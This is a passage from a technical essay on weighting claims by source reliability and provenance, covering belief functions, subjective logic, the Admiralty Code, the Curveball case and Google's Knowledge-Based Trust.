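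If the second and third articles are copies of the first, the support should have stayed at 0.63. Dempster's rule is meant only for distinct evidence. Denœux explains this as a requirement to count no elementary item of evidence twice, and Shenoy (2023) also describes avoiding double-counting as the essence of Dempster's definition. But the rule, like MYCIN's certainty-factor formula, uses only the numbers, so it gives the same result whether or not the reports are distinct.

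Denœux's "cautious rule" combines reports whose sources may overlap in unknown ways. When two simple reports support the same claim, the rule keeps the smaller of their uncommitted shares instead of multiplying them, so a copy leaves the support at 0.63. But an independent report of the same strength also leaves it at 0.63. An assistant without provenance information will therefore either count copies as new evidence or ignore corroboration.

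Part of the doubt about two sources can also have a common cause. In another of Shafer's examples, Betty and Sally each testify that they heard a burglar in his house, but both might have mistaken a dog for a burglar. He handles this by separating the evidence into three independent items: the evidence about a dog, Betty's reliability and Sally's reliability.

Suppose the support for "there was no dog" is 0.7 and each woman is reliable with probability 0.9. Either report alone then supports a burglar to degree 0.63. Applying Dempster's rule directly to the two reports gives 0.863, but this counts the doubt about the dog twice, as if it were two independent doubts. If the evidence about the dog and each woman's reliability are treated as three separate items, at least one woman is reliable with probability 0.99, and the support is 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693. The combined support is therefore 0.63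 if the reports share every source of doubt, 0.693 if they share only the doubt about the dog, and 0.863 if they share none.

Belief functions do make some retractions easy. Denœux describes an operation that removes a report by division, reversing the multiplication that combined it with the others. If the assistant has stored the withdrawn report's uncommitted share, it can divide 0.137 by 0.37 and return to 0.37. This fails if the report left nothing uncommitted, because the assistant would have to divide by zero. Skyrms found a similar problem with learning something by giving it probability one.

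### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed from the late 1990s, represents an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) adds a fourth number, the base rate, which is the probability of the claim before any evidence. The probability of the claim is then the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. If the base rate is the assistant's original credence of 0.2 in the sale, the discounted article gives 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.704, compared with 0.815 when the uncommitted share was split equally.

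An opinion can also be about a source. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) gives an opinion based on p favourable and n unfavourable pieces of evidence a belief of p/(p + n + 2), a disbelief of n/(p + n + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(p + n + 2). If the newsletter has been right seven times and wrong once, the assistant's opinion of its reliability has a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2.

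Discounting multiplies the belief and disbelief in the newsletter's report by the assistant's belief in the newsletter, here 0.7, and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. A report with a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1 ends up with a belief of 0.63 and an uncertainty of 0.37, as under Shafer's rule.

Suppose a second newsletter has been right 70 times and wrong 28 times. The assistant's opinion of it is 0.7 belief, 0.28 disbelief and 0.02 uncertainty, and discounting the same report gives 0.63 belief and 0.37 uncertainty. This is identical to the discounted report from the first newsletter, although the assistant hardly knows the first and knows the second to be mediocre. If each newsletter then gets ten more stories right, belief in the first rises to 0.85 and belief in the second only to about 0.73. Support for the sale should then be 0.765 if the report came from the first newsletter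 and about 0.655 if it came from the second. The assistant can make that correction only if it has stored its opinion of the source separately from the report.

A discounting formula should also generally increase uncertainty. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) examines a simple alternative that doesn't. If an anonymous web page denied the sale with complete certainty, that formula would make the assistant disbelieve in the sale completely, no matter how little it trusted the page.

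Jøsang's method of combining opinions, like Dempster's rule, increases belief when the same report is copied, though it approaches certainty more slowly. Two copies of the discounted article would give a belief of about 0.77, five would give 0.89 and a hundred 0.99. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), which uses the method to combine the judgements of people labelling data, notes that uncertainty tends to zero as opinions accumulate. The 2026 survey reserves the method for independent opinions.

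### When a claim counts against its source

Discounting uses an estimate of a source's reliability to decide how far to believe its claim. The claims can also change the estimate of the source. Shafer considers Betty and Sally each reliable with probability 0.9. If Betty reports that a limb fell on the car and Sally independently reports that none did, they can't both be reliable. The remaining cases are that only Betty is reliable (0.09), only Sally is (0.09), or neither is (0.01). Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19. Sally's report has therefore lowered the probability that Betty is reliable from 0.9 to about 0.47.

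In the model from Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), a single report can have this effect. A reliable source always gives the right answer, while an unreliable one says "yes" with a fixed probability a, whether or not the claim is true. If h is the prior probability of the claim and r is the probability that the source is reliable, then after a "yes"

P(claim) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

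P(reliable) = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

If the sale has a prior probability of 0.2, the source has a reliability of 0.5, and an unreliable source says "yes" at random half the time, then the claim is true in 200 of 1,000 cases. The source is reliable in 100 of these and always says "yes", and it guesses in the other 100 and says "yes" 50 times. The claim is false in the remaining 800 cases. The source is reliable in 400 of these and always says "no", and it guesses in the other 400 and says "yes" 200 times. The source therefore says "yes" in 350 cases. The claim is true in 150 of them, so a "yes" raises the probability of the sale from 0.2 to 0.43. The source is reliable in 100 of them, so the probability that it is reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.29.

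So the report makes the sale more credible and the source less credible. Trust in the source falls whenever the claim's prior probability is lower than the probability of a random "yes". With a prior of 0.8 instead of 0.2, trust would have risen from 0.5 to 0.62.

With only one report, estimating the source's reliability separately makes no difference to the credence in the claim. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows that averaging over whether the source is reliable gives an ordinary likelihood ratio. Here a "yes" has probability 0.75 if the sale happened and 0.25 if it didn't, so the ratio is 3 to 1. That turns odds of 1 to 4 into 3 to 4, again a credence of 0.43. This is a good argument for keeping a single number if the assistant will never hear from the source again.

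This ratio is also the upper limit for the source. A genuine company register entry would settle the matter, but if the same source sent one, the assistant could multiply its odds by no more than 3, because half the time the source's reports are unrelated to the truth. The agent memory systems Nous and Aegis apply a cruder version of this limit, using provenance to cap belief or ranking.

The separate estimate of trust matters when further evidence arrives. If a second, independent source of the same kind confirms the sale, the credence rises from 0.43 to 0.69, and trust in the first source recovers from 0.29 to 0.46. After a third, trust is 0.58, higher than it was at the start. If the later reports were copies of the first, neither number should have changed. A system that counts copies as independent reports therefore overrates both the story and the newsletter, and will give too much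 weight to whatever the newsletter publishes next.

The system can therefore keep separate records for the claim and the source, but it can't estimate them separately. Storing only 0.43 for the claim and 0.29 for the source also leaves out how the two depend on each other. They were independent before the report, but now the sale certainly happened if the source is reliable, and the credence in it goes back to 0.2 if the source is unreliable.

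Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain what goes wrong when a system starts each update from its latest credence and trust. Suppose the source first says "yes" about the sale and then "no". In this model reliable sources never err, so the contradiction proves that the source was guessing. Trust should drop to 0 and credence should return to 0.2. Updating step by step instead gives a credence of 0.29 and a trust of 0.31, or 0.26 and 0.20 if the "no" comes first. Keeping all the reports and recomputing from the original estimates, as in Skyrms's diary, avoids this problem. Merdes and colleagues think this is unrealistic for people, but an assistant with a database could do it for a modest number of reports.

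They also tested how much it helps to revise trust in a source based on what it reports. In their simulations, each agent started with a credence of 0.5 in a claim and received ten reports about it from one source. Two kinds of agent revised their trust after every report. One used a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, and the other used a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can be anything from always right to always wrong. A third kind kept its initial trust of about two-thirds throughout. Averaged over 1,000 runs for each combination of source accuracy and base rate, the final beliefs of the three kinds were about equally accurate. Neither kind that revised its trust learned to recognise a consistent liar, because an agent that starts out trusting a source and has nothing to check it against will take consistent lies for the truth.

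The agents had little to learn from because all ten reports concerned the same claim. Google's Knowledge-Based Trust project had more evidence, since it estimated the accuracy of web sources from their claims about many facts. Merdes and colleagues contrast learning from expectations with learning from outcomes, in which someone compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true. The print shop's assistant could learn from outcomes by checking the newsletter's old stories against the company register.

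### How people combine a message with its source

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people treat message and source as the Bayesian account predicts. They asked 97 sixth-form students in South Wales how convinced someone should be by arguments such as "this drug is safe, because experiments found no side effects". There had been either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Strong evidence and a good source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects (p < 0.01). This extra effect is consistent with a rule that multiplies source and content, though it was much smaller than either main effect.

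In an experiment reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 99 people rated how convincing they found claims such as "one of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium" from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made them. On average, ratings rose by 1.84 points when the source was reliable, such as a clinical nurse specialist, and fell by 0.72 when it was unreliable, such as a drug addict. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 other people, ratings rose by 2.23 for reliable sources and fell by 1.73 for unreliable ones. Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts no change for a completely unreliable source, while Olsson's allows for a fall.

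Other participants rated the sources before and after hearing their claims. Expected claims raised the ratings by about half a point in both the original study and the repeat. Unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12 points in the original but only 0.2 in the repeat, a result too uncertain to show whether there was an effect. In a final experiment with 416 people and no mention of reliability, a neutral claim was 0.64 points more convincing if the same speaker had earlier said something expected rather than unexpected.

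People seem to revise their view of a source based on what it tells them, even without being asked. The experiments don't show that they revise it by the right amount, because a rating of how convincing something is isn't a probability. Collins and colleagues also warn that a person who downgrades everyone who disagrees will find it harder and harder to learn that they are wrong. An assistant that trusted sources for agreeing with its memory would have the same problem, because a false memory could lead it to distrust the sources that would have corrected that memory.

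### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its origin?

Critical thinking textbooks have traditionally treated attacks on the speaker and appeals to authority as fallacies. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the general mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. If the textbooks are right, an assistant should base its credence in a claim only on the claim's content, not on its provenance.

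Collins and colleagues reply that whether the source matters depends on what the hearer can check. The source may not matter for a valid deductive argument, or for one whose facts the hearer can verify. But if a doctor tells a patient that they have a disease, the patient usually can't check, and the doctor's word is the evidence. Its strength depends on how much more likely the doctor is to say this if it is true than if it is false, which is a fact about the doctor. A source may also be passing on evidence. A blood test can be excellent evidence of a disease, but the doctor should have less confidence in the result if the laboratory sometimes mixes up its samples.

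One Calder invoice can contain both kinds of claim. The assistant can add up the lines itself, so it doesn't matter who sent the total. But it may have to take on trust that Northfield delivered the paper.

A bad origin doesn't make a claim false. Shafer's discounting is consistent with this, because doubt about a source moves support to the uncommitted share, which favors neither the claim nor its denial. Treating a source's word as evidence for the opposite does count the claim's origin against it, so it needs a better justification than discounting does.

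### Three attitudes to a weak source

An assistant can ignore a weak source, give its reports less weight, or treat them as evidence for the opposite. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, compare models that cover all three. The choice among these depends on how often the source says "yes" when the claim is true and how often it says "yes" when the claim is false.

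| How often the source says "yes" if the claim is true / false | What the assistant should do | Credence after a "yes", from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | Ignore it | 0.20 |
| 60% / 40% | Give it little weight | 0.27 |
| 20% / 80% | Believe the opposite | 0.06 |

Ignoring a source is right if its answers are unrelated to the truth. Bovens and Hartmann assume this of every unreliable source, which Claveau considers a limitation of their model in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. The assumption fits a website that publishes invented company news better than it fits a biased website.

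Giving a report less weight suits a source that is right somewhat more often than chance, or one that may be either good or useless. The discount should be based on the source's track record if it has one. For sources without one, Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, argues against assuming equal reliability and proposes accepting only what holds under every possible assignment of reliability. If two unknown websites name different buyers for Northfield, the assistant would accept only that someone bought it.

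Believing the opposite of what a source reports makes sense only if the source is wrong more often than chance, and simulations by Merdes and colleagues suggest that a system will seldom detect such a source from its reports alone. A dishonest source who knows that the assistant believes the opposite of what he says can also make it reject a true claim by asserting it.

Even a perfectly reliable source can mislead someone who doesn't know why it made a particular report. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer illustrates this with a puzzle about three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl. One will be executed, each with probability one-third, and the others will go free. The guard knows who will die but may not tell Art anything about his own fate. Art persuades him to name another prisoner who will go free, and the guard truthfully names Carl. If Art just rules Carl out,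 his estimate of his own risk rises from one-third to one-half. It would have risen by the same amount if the guard had named Bob, so Art would have become more pessimistic whichever name he heard.

Art should ask how likely the guard was to name Carl in each case. If Bob is the one to die, the guard had to name Carl. If Art is the one to die, the guard could have named either Bob or Carl. Assuming he would have chosen at random, Art's risk is still one-third and Bob's has risen to two-thirds. Discounting the guard's report for unreliability would not have given Art this answer, because the guard never lies. Shafer warns that people who update on whatever information arrives, without modelling how it reaches them, may be open to manipulation by those who supply it. An assistant that reads Calder's press page is in a similar position if the company publishes only good news, so a provenance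 record should include how the source chose what to report, if that is known.

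## The Admiralty Code: two ratings for every intelligence report

Intelligence services have graded sources and claims separately since the Second World War, when the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised what became known as the Admiralty Code. An officer who receives a report gives it a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information, and is supposed to judge the two independently. NATO and many police services use the code or a variant of it. Psychologists have studied how people assign and read the grades since the 1960s, and their research provides evidence on whether people who give two separate ratings also judge them independently.

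### Grading a report

These are the labels from the US Army's 1971 field manual. NATO's 2016 version calls the top number "completely credible".

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
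| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports proved true. The number indicates how likely the reported fact is, given everything else the officer knows.

Suppose an informant tells a patrol that twelve enemy trucks crossed a bridge last night. His information has usually been right, so the officer gives him a B. Nobody else has reported the trucks, but the enemy has been moving supplies that way all week, so the officer adds a 2 and sends the report on as B2. If a second informant watched the bridge himself and reports the same trucks, the officer can change the number to 1. If the second informant only heard about the trucks from the first, the number should stay at 2. If an aerial photograph then shows that the bridge had collapsed the day before, the officer changes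 the number to 5. The letter stays B for now, but the mistake goes on the informant's record.

British police forces use a shorter variant, with three grades for the source and five for the information. Its information grades, unlike the Admiralty Code's, distinguish what the source knows directly from what the source heard from someone else, so a colleague who reads the report later can see that a claim was hearsay.

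### How often the two grades match

*Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969) describes a 1968 field study by Baker, McKendry and Mace, who examined every message that two US Army divisions filed during seven days of an exercise. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) reports that the six grades on the diagonal (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 and F6), out of 36 possible, made up 87 percent of the ratings the officers gave. B2 alone made up 74 percent.

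The popularity of B2 doesn't fully explain this. If 74 percent of the grades were B2 and only 13 percent were off the diagonal, the overall shares of B and of 2 averaged at most 80.5 percent. If officers had chosen letters and numbers independently, with those shares, at most 65 percent of the grades would have been B2 and at most 69 percent would have been on the diagonal.

Still, matching grades aren't necessarily wrong. Good sources tend to report true things, and Samet points out that an officer who knows nothing else about a claim can only expect it to be as accurate as its source usually is. The exercise may also have given the officers little to distinguish. Ringel and colleagues note that training scenarios rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages, and that these short field reports nearly always came from the army's own troops and patrols. Perhaps most of the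 reports deserved a B2. Nobody compared the grades with the truth, so the study can't show how many were wrong. But a reader who already knew the letter would have learned little from the number.

Other findings suggest that the officers gave little thought to either rating. When they had no standard form and wrote on plain paper, they left the ratings out. The Army's new computer system rejected any message without both, so officers had to enter something. In a 2019 review of how intelligence services evaluate information, Daniel Irwin and David Mandel suggest that B2 is also the safest grade to defend, because it presents the information as valuable without making the rater look overconfident or uncritical.

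The Army gave officers a flow chart of yes-or-no questions to help them choose a grade, but it made them neither faster nor more accurate. In a test on an intelligence course, according to Samet, officers' ratings for "accuracy", the Army's name for the credibility scale, differed from the school's answers about half the time. They did much better on reliability.

### What a grade means to its readers

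Samet tested 37 US Army captains who were about to finish an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task he gave them a report's letter and asked how likely each number was, or the reverse. Ten treated the two ratings as unrelated, as the field manual required. The other 27 expected them to match, so that a C source would most often come with a 3. When asked directly, 24 captains said they couldn't truly make the two judgements independently.

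The captains also disagreed about what the labels meant. Their estimates of the chance that a report from a "fairly reliable" source was true ranged from 40 to 80 percent, as did their estimates for "possibly true". They agreed much more on order. When Samet ranked the 25 combinations from A1 to E5 by the probabilities each captain had assigned, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 would be an identical order. That is good enough for deciding which report to read first, but not for a decision with a threshold, such as the 0.952 at which the print shop should pay Calder's invoice.

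The number affected these judgements more than the letter did. Lowering the source rating by two grades reduced the estimated probability about as much as lowering the information rating by one. On average, the captains gave a report from an unreliable source about a 75 percent chance of being true if other sources had confirmed it, but gave an improbable report from a completely reliable source a 38 percent chance.

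Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, found a more even balance between source and information among 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts. The analysts saw grades without reports and rated how accurate, informative, trustworthy and usable information with those grades would be. On accuracy, they rated E1 above A5, as Samet's captains would have, but saw no clear difference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. On trustworthiness, they gave more weight to the source in all three comparisons, although the question was about the information. So how readers combine the marks depends partly on the question. A group of 175 members of the public, few of whom had seen the scales before, gave broadly similar answers, which suggests that training in the code doesn't account for much of the pattern.

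In an experiment published by Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues in 2023, analysts who rated the same grade twice gave more consistent answers when its two marks agreed than when they conflicted, as in A5. But Kelly and colleagues point out that the scoring formula favoured extreme answers, which matching grades like A1 and E5 tend to produce. With a different formula, which mildly penalises extreme answers, analysts were most consistent on moderately mismatched grades such as A3. The researchers regard it as an open question whether conflicting grades give readers the most trouble.

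### Problems with the scales

On the credibility scale, grades 2 to 5 are degrees of likelihood, but grade 1, "confirmed by other sources", describes a kind of evidence. Samet asks what an officer should do when a few sources confirm one another about something highly improbable. Grade 1 also doesn't identify the confirming sources. If one of them later turns out to be a liar or to have been repeating the original source, a reader who has only the "1" can't tell that the grade is no longer justified.

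An older NATO standard described grade 5 as information that contradicts earlier reports or conflicts markedly with a target's established pattern of behaviour. This makes sense as long as the target keeps behaving as before. If the target changes its plans, the first accurate report of the change may get a 5 because it doesn't match earlier reports or behaviour.

The letter has a different weakness, since it applies to the source in general. A dock worker may be right about nearly every ship that arrives and wrong about what the crates contain, and a single B doesn't show the difference. Samet suggests giving a source that reports often separate reliability ratings for different kinds of information.

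There is also no rule for combining the marks. A reader can't safely apply a discounting formula like Shafer's without knowing whether the rater already took the source into account when choosing the number. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and the officer knows only that the source is right seven times in ten, so the officer puts the claim's probability at 0.7. A reader who assumes that this figure reflects the content alone will discount it for the source's reliability and get 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Another reader, who treats the source's record and the officer's estimate as independent evidence, will multiply odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 and get 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.84. The correct answer is still 0.7, because both readers counted the source twice, which made the first reader's figure too low and the second's too high.

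### Curveball: nearly a hundred reports from one man

Circular reporting occurs when one account reaches an analyst by several routes and so appears to be independently confirmed. A related problem occurs when one source produces many reports and the analyst mistakes their number for corroboration.

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that the country had mobile plants for making biological weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that nearly all the information about these plants had come from one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on his account, which the US Defense Intelligence Agency turned into almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The commission also found that constant repetition in the daily intelligence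 briefings on Iraq's weapons for the president and other senior officials had left an impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

An officer who checked Curveball's fiftieth report against the file would have found that it agreed with the previous forty-nine. That agreement is some evidence that Curveball could keep his story straight, but all fifty reports depended on his honesty. The officer would need to know that they came from the same person to avoid counting the earlier ones as confirmation. Intelligence services often disguise their sources in the reports they share, for good reason, which makes it harder to tell when reports have the same source.

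The agencies' October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes also used a report on mobile plants from a second man, a defector. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it hadn't withdrawn his report, and analysts kept using it. The agency had in effect changed his reliability rating to E without finding the claims based on his report. Although grading each source's reliability would not have prevented this, a link from each source to everything derived from it would at least have shown analysts what to remove.

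### One likelihood, or better grades

Samet concluded that the Army should replace the two marks with one number for how likely a report is to be true, based on all the evidence, including the source. By then NATO staff had also argued for numbers, which would be easier for computers to process and for speakers of different languages to understand. The captains favoured a single scale by 21 to 16. Samet's proposal would not have fully merged the two ratings, because he wanted the Army to go on measuring each source's reliability in a separate record. He also expected "formidable problems" in getting raters to give accurate probabilities, meaning that about 70 percent of the reports they rated at 0.7 would turn out to be true.

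Others would keep two ratings but define them better. Kelly and colleagues mention a proposal by Icard that grades the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, with a separate description for each of the nine combinations. This distinguishes a source who makes mistakes from one who lies, which a letter based on past accuracy can't do. Irwin and Mandel have proposed a list of questions for analysts to ask themselves about each report, and also suggested having several people rate it and pooling their ratings.

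The best case for keeping two marks comes from Samet's own figures. His captains gave B4 and D3 the same average probability of being true, 0.48. A B4 report is a doubtful claim from a usually reliable source, and an officer might go back and ask the source whether he misunderstood what he saw. A D3 report is a possible claim from a usually unreliable source, and the officer would do better to look for another witness. An officer who has only the 0.48 can't tell which to do.

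The grades F and 6 are useful too, because they let an officer record that nobody knows whether a new source is reliable or a new claim is true. Samet's objection was that they also give raters an easy way to avoid a difficult evaluation.

### Two fields in a machine's memory

A system that stores source reliability in one field and credence in another has the same layout as the Admiralty Code, and it can end up with the same run of matching ratings, like the Code's B2s. If a language model reads a story on a respected news site and fills in both fields at once, it may derive one from the other. Making both fields compulsory, as the Army's computer did, ensures only that neither is left blank.

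Developers can make the judgements more separate by changing the order of the work. Before the model sees a new claim, the software can calculate the source's reliability from earlier claims that somebody has checked. The model can then compare the new claim with other evidence without seeing the source's name. If other reports support the claim, the system can store their identifiers instead of the word "confirmed", so it can later check whether they were copies. It should then calculate the credence from all of this, and that credence will rightly tend to be higher for more reliable sources.

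A correlation between the fields is therefore a poor test of whether the design has worked. A better test is whether the content assessment helps predict which claims are true once the source's reliability is known. That requires a sample of claims known to be true or false, which the Army's field study did not have.

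## Google's Knowledge Vault and Knowledge-Based Trust: inferring which web sources are accurate

The letter in the Admiralty Code depends on a record of which earlier reports proved true. Nobody keeps such a record for most claims on the web. In 2014 and 2015, researchers at Google tried to work largely without one by using the same data to estimate both which claims were true and which websites were accurate.

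### One probability for each fact

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Subjects and objects are points in the graph, and the predicate labels the link between them. Freebase, the largest open knowledge graph at the time, contained 637 million facts but had no birthplace for 71 percent of its people and no nationality for 75 percent. In *Knowledge Vault*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) tried to fill such gaps by collecting facts from the whole web.

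Google's researchers used extractors, programs that turn web content into triples, on sentences, page layouts, tables and webmasters' own annotations. The extractors produced 1.6 billion different triples, many of which conflicted. If an extractor returned Kenya as Obama's birthplace, a spam site might have made the claim, or the extractor might have assigned Obama his father's birthplace.

Knowledge Vault gives each triple a single probability. For each type of extractor, it uses the extractor's average confidence and the square root of the number of sources in which the extractor found the triple. The square root keeps very famous facts from dominating. It combines these numbers with a prior probability based only on patterns in Freebase, such as the tendency of siblings to attend the same school. A last step calibrates the results so that, for example, about 90 percent of the triples with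 a probability of 0.9 are true.

The prior can make a large difference. The extractors found two indirect statements that the hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which gave the triple a probability of 0.14. Freebase already recorded that he was born and raised in Madison, and adding the prior raised the probability to 0.61. Across the whole collection, the prior increased the number of triples with a probability above 0.9 from about 100 million to 271 million, a third of which were new to Freebase.

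The calibration depends on labels derived from Freebase, which can be wrong. If Freebase listed any value for a subject and predicate, the researchers counted every unlisted value as false. Freebase often lists only about five actors for a film, so a correct sixth actor would be counted as false. The system had a 96 percent chance of ranking a random true triple above a random false one when tested against these labels, and an 87 percent chance when tested against labels from human raters.

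The 0.61 for Richter is a merged score that depends on how many sources contain the triple but not on which ones, so a gossip site counts as much as an encyclopedia. However, Google kept the provenance of each triple, including the extractor, the web address and the surrounding context, so it could later use the sources differently.

### Misread pages and mistaken pages

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, used that provenance to estimate accuracy, but treated each pair of an extractor and a page as one source. Their error analysis showed why this was a problem. Of the 25 false triples they examined, only one was actually on the page. The extractors had introduced the rest through errors such as mistaking part of an album's title for the artist's name or confusing the musical *Les Misérables* with the novel.

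A false claim is a source error if it appears on the page, and an extraction error if an extractor misreads the page. A source error should lower a system's trust in the site, while an extraction error should lower its trust in the extractor and perhaps lead it to read the page again. An extraction error isn't evidence against the site. A system that records only the combined accuracy of a source and an extractor can't determine which of them to trust less.

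Merging the extractor and the page into one source also hides a form of copying. If one extraction program makes the same mistake on a thousand pages, it looks like a thousand sources agree. Triples with 1,000 extractor–page pairs behind them were only 75 percent accurate. Among triples with the same number of pairs, those found by at least eight extractors were on average 70 percent more accurate than those found by only one. The system already had the number of extractors for each triple, but counting pairs left it out.

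### Knowledge-Based Trust, step by step

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) separates extraction errors from errors in the source. Its model distinguishes between what an extractor returned, what the page contains and what is true, of which only the first is known for certain. For each web source, the model estimates an accuracy A, the probability that a value the source gives is correct. For each extractor, it estimates R, the probability that the extractor returns a triple the page contains, and Q, the probability that it returns one the page doesn't contain.

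The paper's example has eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as USA, two give Kenya and two don't mention it. The extractors make many mistakes and return USA and Kenya 12 times each, so a simple count is a tie.

The model first estimates what each page contains. It multiplies the odds that a page contains a value by R/Q for every extractor that returned the value and by (1 − R)/(1 − Q) for every extractor that didn't. The best extractor has an R of 0.99 and a Q of 0.01, so its result raises or lowers the odds by a factor of 99. The worst has 0.17 for both, so its results don't change the odds.

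A poor extractor (R = 0.33, Q = 0.22) returned USA from one of the two Kenya pages, which multiplies the odds that the page contains that claim by 1.5. None of the other extractors returned USA, and together they reduce the odds to about 1 in 12,000, so the model treats USA as a misreading of the page. Two extractors returned Kenya from a page with no nationality on it, and the model assigns a probability of about 0.07 that this page contains the Kenya claim.

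The next step estimates which value is true. If there are n possible false values, each page that contains a value multiplies that value's weight by nA/(1 − A), where A is the page's accuracy. With ten false values and an accuracy of 0.6 for every page, the factor is 15. USA appears on four pages and has a weight of 15⁴ = 50,625, Kenya appears on two and has a weight of 15² = 225, and the nine values that appear on no page have a weight of 1 each. Each value's probability is its weight divided by the total of 50,859, which gives 0.995 for USA and 0.004 for Kenya.

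The model can then update its estimate of each source's accuracy:

A = sum of P(source contains the triple) × P(triple is true) / sum of P(source contains the triple)

Suppose the extractors return three triples from the newsletter that reported the Calder sale. Two are almost certainly on its site (probabilities 1 and 0.9) and are probably true (0.95 and 0.8). The third, that Northfield owns Calder, is false, but the site has only a 0.1 chance of containing it, because an extractor probably swapped the names. Weighting each triple by the probability that it is on the site gives the newsletter an accuracy of (0.95 + 0.72 + 0)/(1 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 0.835. A system that attributed all three triples to the newsletter would give it (0.95 + 0.8 + 0)/3, or about 0.58.

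Finally, the model updates R and Q for each extractor and repeats the process with the new values. The researchers started all sources at a default accuracy of 0.8 and ran five rounds. This method of alternately estimating facts and source accuracy is known as truth discovery, and later systems have applied it to the documents that a language model retrieves.

From the third round on, the estimate of what is true also affects the estimate of what each page contains. In the example, once Kenya looks false, the probability that the page with no nationality contains it falls from 0.066 to 0.045. This is reasonable when most false triples come from extractors misreading pages. But an unlikely claim that a site really did make also counts somewhat less against the site, especially if only one or two extractors found it.

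Many pages have too few facts for a reliable estimate of their accuracy. About 74 percent of pages yielded fewer than five triples. One version of the method pools such pages with others from the same website and splits very large sources to save computing time.

### Results on 2.8 billion facts

The researchers first tested the model on invented data, for which they knew the right answers. The data came from ten sources that were right 70 percent of the time and were read by five rather poor extractors. Separating extraction errors from source errors gave better estimates of both the facts and the sources' accuracy. As the researchers added more extractors, the older method's estimates of the sources got worse because it counted the additional misreadings as source errors, while the new method's estimates stayed about as good.

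"Knowledge-Based Trust" then tested its method on 2.8 billion triples that 16 extractors had collected from over two billion pages. Separating extractors' errors from sources' errors reduced the average squared error of the triples' probabilities from 0.131 to 0.105. Starting each source at an accuracy calculated from Freebase, instead of the default, helped more, reducing the error to 0.063 for the older method and 0.054 for the new one. Freebase also supplied most of the labels for scoring the results, which probably makes them look better than they should. Still, they suggest that checking sources against known facts improves the probabilities more than better modeling of agreement among unchecked sources. The new method gave probabilities for only 86 percent of the triples, compared with 95 percent for the older one.

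Dong gives a real version of the Obama example in a set of slides, *Knowledge Fusion and Knowledge-Based Trust*. The extractors returned Kenya as Obama's nationality 2,087 times and USA 2,481 times. One of the Kenya results came from an article about the controversy over his birthplace, and another from a Ugandan newspaper's report that he would respect the result of Kenya's election. The model estimated a probability of 0.79 that the article claimed Obama was Kenyan, but only 0.13 that the newspaper did. It put the probability that the claim was true at 0, so the falsehood lowered the article's score but hardly affected the newspaper's.

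The model produced trust scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The researchers compared these scores with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. In a random sample of 2,000 websites, the two were almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust. The researchers manually checked 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5.

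This check provides little evidence about the sites with low scores, some of which may have been accurate but had their facts extracted incorrectly. A site can also get a high score from trivial facts. Twelve of the 100 sites had too few non-trivial facts. For example, most of the triples extracted from a site about Hindi films stated that a film was in Hindi. Dong also notes that the method could reliably score fewer than a fifth of websites, and that 95 of the 100 sampled sites consisted mainly of tables and similar structured data. A trust score based on birth dates and film casts may not show whether a newspaper's political reporting is accurate.

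### When the majority copies one mistake

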